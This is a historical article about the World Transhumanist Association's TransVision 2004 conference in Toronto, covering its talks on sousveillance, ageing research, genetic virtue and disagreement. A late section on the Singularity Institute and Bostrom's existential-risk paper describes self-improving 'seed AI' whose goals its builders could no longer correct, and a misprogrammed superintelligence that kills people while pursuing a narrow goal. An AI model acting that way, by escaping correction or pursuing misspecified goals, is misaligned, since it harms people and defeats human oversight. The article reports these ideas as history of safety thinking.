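# TransVision 2004: The World Transhumanist Association's Conference in Toronto

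## The association and the organisation of the Toronto meeting

TransVision 2004 was the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), a volunteer organisation founded in 1998 by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce and later renamed Humanity+. It ran from Friday 6 to Sunday 8 August 2004 at the University of Toronto, under the title "Art and Life in the Posthuman Era". The two best-known participants were Steve Mann, a Toronto engineering professor who builds and wears his own computers, and Stelarc, an Australian performance artist who wires his body to machines. Most of the evidence about the meeting comes from attendees, especially its chief organiser, and from a few journalists.

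Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Declaration*, gave a version for use in conversation: "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". Transhumanists disagree about how strong the "should" is. Campbell and Walker (2005), in *Religion and Transhumanism*, wrote more cautiously that humans should, or should be permitted to, remake human nature. Transhumanists have argued both for a right to alter one's own body, which requires only that other people not interfere, and for a duty to improve oneself, which applies even to people who are content as they are.

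A posthuman is a possible future being whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. Zentastic's *New article posted* (2004), a blog post from the week after the conference, quotes Bostrom on the premise behind the idea, which is that the current human species is "a comparatively early phase" of its development.

Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, found the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 book by the biologist Julian Huxley and quoted the passage. *No death, please, I'm bionic*, a report on the conference in the local weekly NOW Toronto, was therefore wrong to credit the word to the futurist FM-2030. FM-2030 did promote the noun "transhuman", short for "transitional human", meaning someone whose technology and way of life form a link to a posthuman era.

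The WTA came late to the movement. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The institute held its first conference in 1994, but its email list probably mattered more, since Bostrom says that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He also credits More with the first definition of transhumanism in the modern sense. More's version, extropianism, had a clear libertarian slant, and one of its principles was "spontaneous order", the idea that good arrangements emerge from free individuals without a planner. According to Bostrom, More later replaced that principle with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control but is less plainly a market doctrine. The NOW reporter still found Extropians in 2004 who favoured "spontaneous order"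 and wanted government kept out, though they had toned down their rhetoric since the 1980s. More may have revised the principles before these members changed their politics.

Bostrom was at the London School of Economics when he announced the new association on 2 February 1998. Its mission statement, published in *Announcement* (Bostrom 1998), set the goal of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". It promised a journal, conferences and work with the media, and committed the association to raising awareness of both the risks and the benefits of the new technologies. Membership was free. Six years later Bostrom told NOW that the WTA was meant to help transhumanism become a "more academically respectable and intellectually serious inquiry". According to his history, he and Pearce also wanted a base for transhumanists of all political views, and they wanted to shed the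 "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings.

The WTA and the Extropy Institute differed much more in their politics and the audience they hoped to win than in what they thought technology could do. They were also on good terms. Max More contributed to the WTA's founding FAQ, and Natasha Vita-More, the Extropy Institute's president, was on the published speaker lists for the WTA's conferences at Yale in 2003 and in Toronto in 2004.

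The WTA was slow to gain respectability. In *WTA Update (27 February 2001)* (Bostrom, 2001), Bostrom and Pearce told members that the many papers submitted to the association's journal over the past year had all failed peer review, except one that had recently passed. They were also looking for someone to take a leading role in the WTA, for perhaps an hour or two a week. Bostrom dates the change to a meeting later in 2001 with James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, and Mark Walker, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who had just taken over the journal. Hughes became secretary. The WTA then adopted a constitution, incorporated as a non-profit and began building a network of local groups.

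### From Weesp to Yale

The organisers of TransVision 2006 listed every earlier conference in the series: Weesp in the Netherlands (1998), Stockholm (1999), London (2000), Berlin (2001), Yale (2003), Toronto (2004) and Caracas (2005). They listed none for 2002, so the series was not quite annual. Toronto was the sixth meeting and the second outside Europe.

The first TransVision was a weekend at a hotel. Staring (1998), in *TransVision '98*, invited people on behalf of the Dutch group Transcedo and offered nine single and nine double rooms, with extra beds possible if more than 27 people wanted to stay. A single room for two nights, with meals, cost $150. The programme had five presentations, including one by Bostrom on the WTA and one on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom (1998), in *WTA Update 2*, reported that much of the discussion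 dealt with practical matters and with what Europe could contribute.

The Stockholm meeting was not much grander. The Swedish group Aleph hosted it at Långholmen, a former prison converted into a conference hotel. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who spoke at most of these meetings, reported participants from seven countries in *Transhumanists go to jail!* (Sandberg, 1999). He also noted that advertising transhumanism directly did not seem to work, and that people joined when they heard that a movement already shared their ideas. This conclusion would have been useful in Toronto five years later. One speaker, Alexander Bard, suggested that transhumanism might do better as a social network than as a philosophy.

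The London meeting was the first attempt to reach a wider public. den Otter (1999), in *TransVision 2000 mailing list*, called the earlier meetings small, "inside" gatherings and promised something larger and more open. The WTA and the British group of Alcor, a cryonics organisation, hosted the meeting. The provisional programme in Bostrom (2000), in *TVMM*, listed talks by Sandberg on the neuroscience of uploading (the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer), Bostrom on the ethics of machine intelligence, and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, on his life as a cyborg.

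The German association De:Trans published abstracts for the Berlin conference. The programme that Prengel (2001) circulated in *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin* scheduled João Pedro de Magalhães to survey theories of ageing, which he discussed again in Toronto, and Sandberg to defend "morphological freedom", the freedom to modify one's own body. Bostrom's paper was to classify existential risks, threats that could end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroy its potential. Machine intelligence and human extinction were thus established TransVision subjects well before 2004.

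The 2003 conference at Yale, "The Adaptable Human Body: Transhumanism and Bioethics in the 21st Century", differed from the earlier meetings. Its list of talks, in Hughes (2003), *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*, resembles the programme of an academic bioethics conference. Lawyers spoke on the boundaries of personhood and philosophers on human–animal chimeras, a panel discussed fairness in sport, and several papers dealt with disability. Bostrom argued that posthumans could have dignity too. Walker argued that we have a duty to improve ourselves, and thought that transhumanists who spoke only of rights conceded too much to their opponents.

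Opponents came as well. Gregory Stock of UCLA and George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, were to debate whether humans should accept or reject "the genetic path to the post-human", with Annas arguing for rejection. A year later, Dvorsky (2004) wrote in *Transhumanism Evolves in Silence* that the Yale conference had forced transhumanism onto wary academics and that bioethicists around the world had discussed it regularly ever since. He was a partisan and gave no examples, but the speaker list supports the first claim.

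### A local team and a cultural theme

George Dvorsky organised the Toronto meeting, which took him a year to prepare. According to NOW Toronto, he and Simon Smith had started the Toronto Transhumanist Association and the online magazine Betterhumans in 2002. Smith, the editor-in-chief of Betterhumans, helped organise the event and ran much of the promotion.

The organisers wanted a different conference from the one at Yale. Dvorsky wrote that the aim this time was to show "the cultural and sociological side of transhumanism" and to reach parts of society that a bioethics conference would not. Mann and Stelarc were central to that plan because both had followings independent of the WTA. Inviting people who modify their bodies with implants, tattoos and surgery was also central. Shannon Larratt, who ran the body-modification magazine BME, came at Betterhumans' request. Dvorsky thought transhumanists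 and body modifiers shared an obvious interest in the freedom to change one's own body.

The theme also explains the choice of partner. The McLuhan Program in Culture and Technology, a unit of the University of Toronto, carried on the work of the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who had described technologies as extensions of human faculties. Dvorsky called the Program a sponsor, but in its newsletter of 15 July the Extropy Institute (2004) said only that the WTA was holding the conference "in cooperation with" it, so it is unclear whether the Program gave money. The Program did provide a speaker, Robert Logan, a former colleague of McLuhan's, who introduced Mann's keynote and talked about the links between McLuhan's thought and transhumanism. Dvorsky, who was watching, felt that two schools of futurist thought were meeting.

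The newsletter named a third partner, Transhumanist Arts & Culture, and asked readers to submit digital art for the conference. The Extropy Institute, which was older than the WTA, was evidently willing to work with it, since it advertised the event. In the same issue, the institute announced an online forum for futurist groups, due to open two weeks after the Toronto conference, in which "no one organization dominates", so it may also have been a little wary of being absorbed by the WTA.

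Anyone could propose a talk. In May, Emerson (2004) told readers of *The SIAI Voice*, the bulletin of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a sponsor of the conference, that proposals would be accepted until 1 June and that registration would cost between $100 and $150. Emerson named seven speakers: Mann, Stelarc, Hughes, Bostrom, Vita-More, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and the writer Howard Bloom. The announcement came nearly three months before the conference, so it is weak evidence that any particular speaker attended. Dvorsky's account is further evidence that Mann, Stelarc, Hughes, Bostrom and de Grey did.

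The main venue was the McLeod auditorium in the university's Medical Sciences Building, which had a screen large enough for Mann to run three video projections at once. The meeting was meant to attract the general public, but Larratt complained in BME's *TransVision 2004 Coverage PART ONE* that the conference website gave neither an address nor the name of the building, and that he had to search online for the auditorium.

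### The symposium on faith

The day before the conference opened, the WTA held a one-day symposium on religion at Trinity College, University of Toronto, where Walker had been a research fellow. This is probably why the Extropy Institute's July newsletter gave the conference dates as 6–8 August in one place and 5–8 August in another, as the longer span would include the symposium. The symposium is called "Faith, Transhumanism and Hope" in the notice of Bostrom's talk there and "Transhumanism, Faith and Hope" in Campbell and Walker's account.

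Walker and Heidi Campbell, a communication scholar at Texas A&M University, trace the symposium to 2003, when members of a Templeton-backed summer seminar on Christianity and science at Oxford invited Bostrom to an informal conversation. The group afterwards wrote a working paper that identified some shared ground, such as the desire for eternal life and for a perfected self, and one serious difficulty, which was that fallible humans would be engineering their own perfection. Campbell and Walker began exchanging papers, and discussion spread to the WTA's email list and its executive. In July 2004 a small workshop was held at Green College, Oxford, for people who could not travel to Canada. A moral theologian argued there that a longer life span differs from eternal life, and a WTA member explained how he combined transhumanism with religious belief.

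Bostrom presented *Transhumanism and Religion* (2004) in Toronto, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Religion and Transhumanism* (2015) lists as an invited presentation. Campbell and Walker call the day uneven, with "new highs and lows". The low came in the open discussion near the end, when several transhumanists discussed how to manipulate religious people out of their ignorance and so recruit them. Some of those present found this painfully embarrassing. Campbell and Walker add that the same view of believers as weak-minded appeared from time to time on transhumanist email lists.

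They had a higher opinion of the prepared papers, several of which appeared in revised form in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in April 2005. In his paper for that issue, Walker argued that a person can consistently be both religious and a transhumanist. He reasoned that if humans are literally children of God, they ought to grow up and become like their parent, and that technology is one way of doing so. He gave NOW's reporter a shorter version of the argument.

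### Piecing together the three days

The WTA's website had a page of presenters, but the order of events has to be pieced together from announcements and participants' reports, which establish only a few details. Dale Carrico, a Betterhumans columnist, announced in Amor Mundi's *TV04 Talk* (2004) that he would speak on Saturday 7 August about the imagery that technology enthusiasts borrow from biology. Mann gave the keynote in the evening, probably on Friday or Saturday, because Dvorsky describes attendees still excited about it the next day, which suggests that another day of the conference followed.

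The remaining events can be put in order but not dated. Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on TransVision 2004* (2004) excerpts a long report by Kip Werking, who won the association's prize for an undergraduate paper. After a presentation by Max More, Werking "stayed in the same auditorium" for a session on ageing, in which Magalhães spoke first, followed by Rafal Smigrodski and then de Grey. His wording suggests that other sessions were running in other rooms. The awards banquet was at a pub north of the campus lecture rooms. De Grey received the H. G. Wells Award for outstanding contributions to transhumanism there, and Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, gave an address defending longer lives.

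## The talks on wearable computing, ageing and genetic enhancement

*The Transhumans Are Coming!* (Bailey, 2004) reports that Steve Mann opened the conference and Stelarc performed on the Saturday evening, so the opening was probably on the Friday evening. This column for *Reason* is the fullest report of what the speakers said, followed by Shannon Larratt's report for BME. Neither man was neutral, since Bailey gave a speech at the conference and Larratt wanted transhumanists to start modifying their own bodies. But both recorded the objections that they and others raised, which George Dvorsky, as organiser, mostly did not.

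### Steve Mann's keynote

Mann called his talk "Glogging: Sousveillance, Cyborglogs, and the right to self-modification". He wore goggles that drew video onto his retinas with a laser, and one of the projections showed his view, so the audience could see themselves as he saw them. In *Sousveillance*, a paper for a multimedia conference that October, Mann (2004) explained how his "EyeTap" devices work. The device catches light on its way to the eye, a computer processes the image, and a laser sends substitute rays into the eye along the paths of the originals. In effect, the camera and the screen are both inside the eye, and the computer can alter what the wearer sees. According to Dvorsky, Mann wanted people to be able to use this to remove billboards and neon signs from their view.

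Because the wearer sees through the camera all day, the device can also record continuously without anyone deciding to film. Mann calls this record a cyborglog, or "glog", and expected such logs to become common. He told people who worried about depending on machines that shoes and clothes also make us worse at surviving in the woods.

The political part of the talk was about sousveillance, Mann's word for people recording those who watch them. "Surveillance" comes from the French for watching from above, and Mann replaced "above" with "below". He argued that anyone who films other people should accept being filmed by them, and proposed a rule that nobody should prohibit sousveillance in a place under surveillance. He then played videos of himself questioning clerks and security guards in a department store. They refused to answer questions about the store's cameras and asked him to turn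 his own off.

Bailey thought that Mann had a point but that the videos were unfair. Mann had chosen to walk onto private property, and the clerks didn't run the store or set its surveillance policy. Mann was also a prestigious professor, and a stranger filming them aggressively would intimidate most people. Bailey guessed that nobody would much care about this once cameras became too small to notice.

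Mann's October paper contains some evidence for Bailey's side, though Mann did not present it that way. He had built a camera into a necklace and let jewellers and pawnbrokers try it on. They did not object, even when he told them what it was, and many of the jewellers wanted to sell it. Mann concluded that people practising sousveillance could treat shop staff as colleagues. The department-store clerks were probably reacting to the confrontation as much as to the recording. Still, Mann had reasons for confronting institutions. He wrote that guards at the Art Gallery of Ontario had pushed him out of the building without first asking him to leave, and the chief curator later cited possible copyright infringement. Mann also claimed more broadly that he met the strongest objections to his cameras in the places that had the most cameras themselves, but he based this on his own experience and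 gave no counts.

Larratt had come to hear about the right to self-modification, the last item in the title, but Mann never mentioned it. When Larratt asked him about it afterwards, Mann knew of no campaign for such a right. If someone tells Mann to take off his equipment, he agrees on condition that they sign a form accepting liability for any resulting injury.

### Aubrey de Grey's forecast

De Grey, a theoretical biologist of ageing at Cambridge, called his plenary talk "The Feasibility and Desirability of Indefinite Youth". He argued that seven kinds of damage cause ageing and that researchers could now treat each as an engineering problem. A Toronto Star preview, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Toronto Prepares For TransVision 2004*, summarised much of the plan by saying that the body would have to make more new cells, delete harmful old ones, stop dangerous mutations and clear out the waste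 that builds up over a lifetime.

His main example was the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy. They carry a small genome of their own, and the by-products of energy production damage it. DNA in the cell's nucleus is far better protected, so de Grey proposed putting the mitochondrial genes there. Bailey wrote that there are only 13 of them, which counts the genes that code for proteins but not the 24 that code for RNA. Thirteen is few enough to make the job look manageable, and Bailey added that researchers had already moved such genes in several organisms. De Grey ended by predicting a "50/50 chance of effectively reversing aging in 25 years", or by 2029.

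Kip Werking, the student prizewinner, wrote in Fight Aging! that he had questioned de Grey about the plan at the awards banquet. Werking had read an argument by S. Jay Olshansky, a longevity researcher, that people who escape one disease soon die of another, so each cure adds less life than expected. He doubted that fixing seven things could be enough. De Grey admitted that other problems remained, but thought them easier to fix and less harmful. Werking still marvelled at his optimism, because the list included heart disease and cancer. De Grey replied that he only had to keep people alive until medicine was adding time to their lives faster than ageing took it away, a point he calls "escape velocity". He believed he could do it with $100 million a year for ten years.

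The forecast has about three years left and looks very unlikely to come true. De Grey's present organisation, the Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation, is still trying to rejuvenate mice. Its *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* describes a study of four treatments, alone and in combination, in 1,000 mice that were about 19 months old at the start. The foundation aims to add 12 months to both the mean and the maximum lifespan. The last mouse died in February 2025. The combined treatments raised the mean, but the oldest survivors did not live radically longer, and the foundation called the result a "qualified win". De Grey writes in *The Mouse That Could Change Everything* that no treatment begun in middle age has yet come close to giving normal mice a full extra year. In 2004 he told the Star that his first step would be a mouse that lived five years instead of three.

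The detailed results give only thin support to de Grey's argument that repairing damage works better than imitating a low-calorie diet. Female mice that received only rapamycin, a drug that imitates some effects of such a diet, did nearly as well as those that received all four treatments. Females that received only the other three, which were meant to repair damage, kept up with the best groups for a year, but their survival then fell to that of the controls. In males, all four together beat rapamycin alone for most of the survival curve. At the 2004 banquet de Grey had told Werking that eating less would add a year or two at most to human life, and that drugs imitating it would have the same limit. The mouse results do not contradict this, since he thought short-lived species benefited more.

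The LEV Foundation's explanation is that one round of repair is too little because the damage returns. This is plausible, and a second study with repeated doses and eight treatments should test it. In *Progress at LEVF* (2025), the foundation expected to begin the main phase around mid-2026 and to have significant results in 2028. On that schedule, complete success would produce rejuvenated mice one year before de Grey's date for reversing ageing.

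Werking's question was a good one, because much depends on whether the list is complete. The foundation itself now warns that repairing only some kinds of damage yields marginal gains, since the others still kill just as soon. De Grey could fairly reply that nobody gave him $100 million a year, and the foundation says it needs about $5 million just to launch the second study. But the prediction, as Bailey reported it, did not depend on funding.

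### Mitochondria, gene networks and graveyard soil

Rafal Smigrodzki (several reports spell the name "Smigrodski") wanted to replace damaged mitochondrial DNA in place. In "How to buy new mitochondria for your old body" he described work with Shah Khan at the company Gencia. Fight Aging!'s *More From TransVision 2004*, which excerpts a report by Anders Sandberg, identifies the method as protofection, a new form of gene therapy. Sandberg found it the most exciting of the proposals. Most of the others also depended on getting genes into cells, so a delivery method as powerful as Smigrodzki implied would make them more plausible. Larratt understood that the treatment might add a decade or more to people's lives.

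Smigrodzki planned to sell the treatment first to people with a rare inherited defect in their mitochondria, and to move on to ageing within a couple of decades. He told the audience he had little choice, because it would be hard to convince governments that ageing is a disease. De Grey, who spoke next, doubted that a company could get a treatment approved or bring it to market if the disease had fewer than a hundred American patients. Werking felt much of the talk was too good to be true.

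Larratt disliked the strategy for a different reason. He thought medicine for rare disorders was not particularly transhumanist until healthy people could have it too. He wrote that he did not want to keep repairing his old Ford Escort when he could have a flying Lamborghini. He also wanted resources to go to improving "the best humans" ahead of people born with crippling diseases. Dvorsky and others took nearly the opposite view of disability, telling NOW Toronto that disabled people were the vanguard of cybernetic augmentation.

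João Pedro de Magalhães of Harvard Medical School spoke on the genetic network of human ageing. He compared species that age at different speeds, rather than young animals with old ones. He measured the speed of ageing by how long a species' death rate takes to double as its members grow older. This doubling time is long in humans, which means that we age slowly. He then showed his online database of ageing-related genes, with a diagram of how they influence one another. Werking, looking at the diagram, compared himself to a child with cancer looking at an array of cancer genes. Sandberg thought the network tangled but not hopeless, given modern genomics. De Grey's foundation instead concludes from this sort of complexity that researchers should leave metabolism alone and repair the damage it causes.

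De Grey's second talk, "Removing toxic aggregates that our cells can't break down", was about substances that accumulate because lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste, cannot digest them. Werking described his remedy as a gene therapy for a defect in mitochondria, while Sandberg described it as a search for bacteria. Sandberg was probably right, because de Grey (2005) set out the same idea in *Medical bioremediation*. Graveyard soil receives many human remains, yet these substances do not accumulate there, presumably because microbes in the soil digest them. Researchers could find the microbes, identify the enzymes they use and engineer those enzymes to work in the human body. Sandberg called the idea very elegant but thought it was too early to judge its usefulness. Even if the microbes exist, their enzymes still have to work inside a human cell without harming it.

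### The awards banquet

Bailey used his address to answer people who think much longer lives would be a bad thing. In *Prolongevity*, the short version he published before the conference, Bailey (2004) asked readers to imagine that everyone catches an infection in the womb that limits life to about 70 years, and that a vaccine would double that limit. He thought our situation was much the same, because ageing is no more or less natural than cholera.

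His opponent was the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, then 73, who had argued in the journal *Gerontology* against doubling the lifespan. According to Bailey, Callahan said that longer lives would not solve war, poverty or family violence, that older people would mostly play more golf and not start new things, and that society ought to solve in advance the problems that long lives would cause for child-rearing, pensions and Medicare.

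Bailey replied to the first point that people do many worthwhile things that do not end war. He answered the second by saying that Callahan's boredom with life did not mean everyone else would be bored, and de Grey called out from the audience, "Why pick on golf?" He replied to the third that nobody had solved the problems of farming, electricity or antibiotics in advance, and that healthy people of 100 could work and save for longer. This reply works only if the added years are healthy, but that was what de Grey and the others were proposing. Bailey was less convincing on population. He suggested that long-lived people would prevent overcrowding by having few children, but then said they might well decide to have children later. He also conceded that old professors who hold on to tenure could be a problem for universities, though he thought companies would adapt.

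Werking won the Haldane Award for "The Posthuman Condition". In his speech he thanked Bostrom for defending transhumanists against "bio-conservatives" such as Leon Kass, then chair of the US President's Council on Bioethics. He also thanked de Grey for trying to save everyone from death. De Grey won the H. G. Wells Award for his contribution that year, according to Kevin Perrott, an attendee quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, August 09 2004* (2004). De Grey admitted it felt odd to accept. He had been wary of calling himself a transhumanist because he did not want to leave everything human behind, but had since decided that transhumanism did not require giving up human pleasures.

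### Mark Walker's "Genetic Virtue"

Walker proposed using biotechnology to make people morally better. He had posted a long draft of the argument, Walker (2003), in *Genetic Virtue*, the previous November. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The point of ethics is to make our lives and the world better.
2. Parents and communities already pursue this by teaching children virtues such as truthfulness, justice and caring.
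3. Teaching can only do so much, because some evil comes from human nature. Every known society has had evil in it, including rich and peaceful ones.
4. Genes influence lasting traits of character, and virtues are traits of this kind.
5. So if we may use biotechnology to make people healthier or cleverer, we should explore using it to make virtue easier to learn.

In practice, parents might test embryos and choose one whose genes made honesty or kindness more likely. Walker defended the plan with an argument he called "companions in innocence". He claimed that any objection to genetic virtue applies equally to moral education, and that since nobody gives up moral education because of such objections, they should not count against genetic virtue either.

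The fourth step is the weakest. Walker cited research in which genetic differences explain 30 to 50 per cent of the differences in personality between people. (Larratt took this to mean that a person inherits 30 to 40 per cent of their behaviour, which is a different claim.) But these studies measured personality traits in general, and Walker admitted that his evidence on virtues was circumstantial. Agreeableness, which includes being helpful and compassionate, is moderately heritable. So is antisocial personality disorder, whose symptoms include habitual lying, though Walker noted that this does not show that honesty is heritable in the general population. Even where a trait is heritable, many genes probably contribute to it, which makes them hard to find and control. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2010) praised Walker's handling of the ethical objections in a later version of the proposal,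 but its main complaint was that he had never identified genes with a clear and strong effect on virtue that biotechnology could manipulate.

In Toronto the audience mostly raised ethical objections. One person said that choosing a child's genes for virtue would take away the child's free will. Bailey answered that children get no extra free will from receiving their genes at random. This seems right, but someone might still object that parents should not choose their child's character. Walker's comparison with moral education answers this better, because parents already try to shape character. In his draft he added that genes influence behaviour without determining it. He also argued that if a virtuous man were cloned, the clone's genes could not prevent him from being truly virtuous, since the same genes had not prevented the original man.

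A neurologist objected that the ability to lie is closely linked to the ability to consider different versions of an idea, so breeding for honesty might reduce intelligence. Walker could reply that honest people can lie but seldom want to. His draft did not treat honesty as an inability to deceive, and it left open whether one should lie to Nazis looking for fugitives. But the neurologist would still be right if the relevant genes worked by weakening the ability to lie, and nobody knew whether they did. Larratt added that selfish and aggressive people had often driven progress, and worried about breeding "well behaved losers". He reported that the audience did not much like the idea of using science to limit people.

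Academics were not much more receptive. A journal later held a forum on the proposal, which its publisher put online in 2016. Walker (2016) acknowledged in *In defense of the Genetic Virtue Program* that most of the contributors were unsympathetic, but one reply, *Genetically engineered people* (2016), agreed with him on free will.

### Prototypes, metaphors and the closing talk

The artist Natasha Vita-More presented imaginary interviews in which "posthuman prototypes" discussed their own design. The prototypes included her own creation "Primo", Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Honda's walking robot Asimo. Larratt had looked forward to the talk but thought it was rubbish. He complained that she misused technical terms and described Asimo as a primitive machine that could only walk up and down stairs. He was even angrier that few transhumanists would openly criticise such a talk, although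 they criticised outsiders harshly. His is the only detailed account of the talk, and he had little patience with artists and philosophers who speculated about posthuman life without trying any of it.

In an abstract posted on Amor Mundi before the conference, Dale Carrico also criticised transhumanist habits of thought. His talk, "Vulgar Biocentrism Among the Technophiles", was to cover several metaphors taken from biology. Some technology enthusiasts point to living cells as proof that molecular machines are possible, although these machines would differ from cells in important ways. Others describe ideas as "memes" that spread like genes, or defend free markets as if they were ecosystems. Carrico did not want to ban such metaphors and admitted using some himself. But he argued that transhumanists, who distrust appeals to what is "natural", should not use biology to make their own preferences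 look like facts. In his graveyard argument, de Grey also treated nature as proof that something is possible. His is a fairly strong example, since the microbes would have to digest the same substances that he wanted to remove.

Sandberg introduced Bostrom, who gave the closing talk. Larratt wrote only that Bostrom made a simple and convincing case for transhumanism. He also remembered someone comparing people's attitude to ageing with Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages become attached to their captors, and he thought it was Bostrom. The attribution is plausible, because Bostrom's "Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", which Werking had recently read, is about a kingdom whose people have learned to accept, and even defend, the dragon that eats them.

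## Artificial intelligence, the Singularity and existential risk at the meeting

Ageing took up far more of the documented programme than artificial intelligence did. Bailey, Larratt, Dvorsky and the NOW Toronto reporter describe several talks about what minds might become, but none about AI as a danger. The strongest evidence that the subject was represented at the conference at all is the list of sponsors. In the May bulletin, Emerson, the new executive director of the Singularity Institute, wrote that the institute was "fortunate to be a sponsor" and would have members "attending or giving presentations".

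It is still unclear who attended from the institute and whether any of them spoke. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, covers its activities in 2004 in some detail but mentions no talk in Toronto. It does mention the institute's talk at Yale the year before, where a volunteer named Michael Anissimov spoke on the potential consequences of smarter-than-human intelligence. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, lists the sponsorship but no talk. These sources are weak, but they make it more likely that the institute's members came to listen rather than speak.

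### What the Singularity Institute wanted

The bulletin defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". AI was only one way to get there; others were connecting brains directly to computers, improving brains by biological means or genetic engineering, and scanning a brain finely enough to run it as a computer program. The institute chose AI because it thought that AI would probably arrive before brain–computer interfaces, and that a small organisation could do more to advance it.

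The institute was small. Emerson was its second full-time employee, and its largest donation in March and April was $7,000. It was looking for donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for its researcher and co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. It planned to build the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and reason across many domains.

This was to be a "seed AI", an AI intelligent enough to improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, so it might go far beyond human intelligence, and its builders might not be able to correct its goals later. The institute therefore wanted the AI to be "Friendly", the institute's term for an AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity. In May 2004 the institute published a new proposal, "Collective Volition", in which the AI would work out what people truly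 wanted from observing human behaviour.

In July the institute also launched a website about *I, Robot*, two days before the film came out. The film took its name from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which three built-in laws require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. Asimov often wrote about how the laws fail, and the institute wanted people to ask whether such rules could ever make an AI moral.

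According to the bulletin, the AI's design was close to completion, but the theory of Friendliness still needed much work. The institute's policy was not to start any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. The rule was very demanding as written, but the bulletin did not specify what would count as a proof or who would check it, and the institute was already recruiting developers. The bulletin also contained the argument that anyone who wanted to accelerate the Singularity should accelerate AI.

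Emerson had to defend this combination two years later, in the comments on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. A commenter called Kip, probably Kip Werking, who had won the student prize in Toronto, asked why people who feared a disaster worked so hard to bring it closer. Emerson answered that the institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and would build it only if the research showed that it was. Kip then quoted the institute's website, which stated its mission as accelerating the Singularity, without that condition. Emerson conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date.

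The 2004 bulletin gives some support to both of them, since it contains both the condition and the hurry. Kip gave the best reason for the hurry, that a careful group might need to get there before a careless one, but he thought it impossible to tell whether speeding up or slowing down was safer.

Several Toronto speakers were sympathetic to the institute. Anders Sandberg endorsed it in the bulletin as one of the few organisations studying how to design the motivations of an intelligent system. Nick Bostrom joined its advisory board in October 2004, and Aubrey de Grey joined later that year.

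### Bostrom on existential risk

Bostrom had already written at length about how the transition to a posthuman future could go wrong. Bostrom (2001) announced a draft paper on the subject in an email, *Existential Risks*. He said he had presented it at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and would present it again at TransVision in Berlin. The WTA's journal published the paper the next year.

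Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable. Genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are the ones that are both global and terminal. He divided such disasters into four kinds:

- In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster.
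- In a crunch, humans live on but permanently lose the chance to become posthuman.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses almost everything we value.

Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the "bangs", below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. Engineered diseases came next. He offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion, and it is too rough to support much more. In his example, which has lasted better than the ranking, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. It does this because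 its makers mistakenly gave it a goal that leaves out everything else they care about, not because it hates anyone.

The definition also suited transhumanists. Because a crunch counts as an existential disaster, a permanent ban on becoming posthuman would be one too, even if everyone lived comfortably under it. Someone who saw no great value in posthumanity would have little reason to class such a ban with extinction.

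Nobody reports that Bostrom presented this work in Toronto. He argued for transhumanism in his closing talk, and his paper at the symposium before the conference was about religion.

### Talks on future minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spoke about disagreement. Bailey reports that Hanson claimed super-rational posthumans won't be able to "agree to disagree", because they will agree on everything. Hanson was probably relying on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aumann proved that if two rational people start from the same prior beliefs and then receive different evidence, their estimates of a probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. "Common knowledge" means that both people know the estimates, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

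They do not have to show each other their evidence. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1.

1. Ann knows that the card is a 1 or a 2, so she says 1/2. She would have said the same about a high card, so Ben learns nothing.
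2. Ben knows that the card is a 1, 2 or 3, so he says 1/3. This tells Ann that it isn't the 4, which she knew already.
3. Ann says 1/2 again. If she had seen a high card, Ben's answer would have told her that it was the 3, and she would now have said 0. So Ben works out that the card is low, and he changes his estimate to 1/2.

Real people often keep disagreeing after they have heard each other out. Hanson explained that we deceive ourselves and have "reasons" to do so. For example, people who believe in themselves can more easily get others to believe in them and do what they want. Super-rational posthumans could not deceive themselves or anyone else, and Bailey wondered whether this meant the end of politicians.

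The theorem does not fully support Hanson's conclusion. It assumes that both people start with the same priors, and it is debatable whether rationality guarantees this. It also applies only to beliefs about facts. Two posthumans could agree on every fact and still want different things, as could the machine and the person it kills in Bostrom's example.

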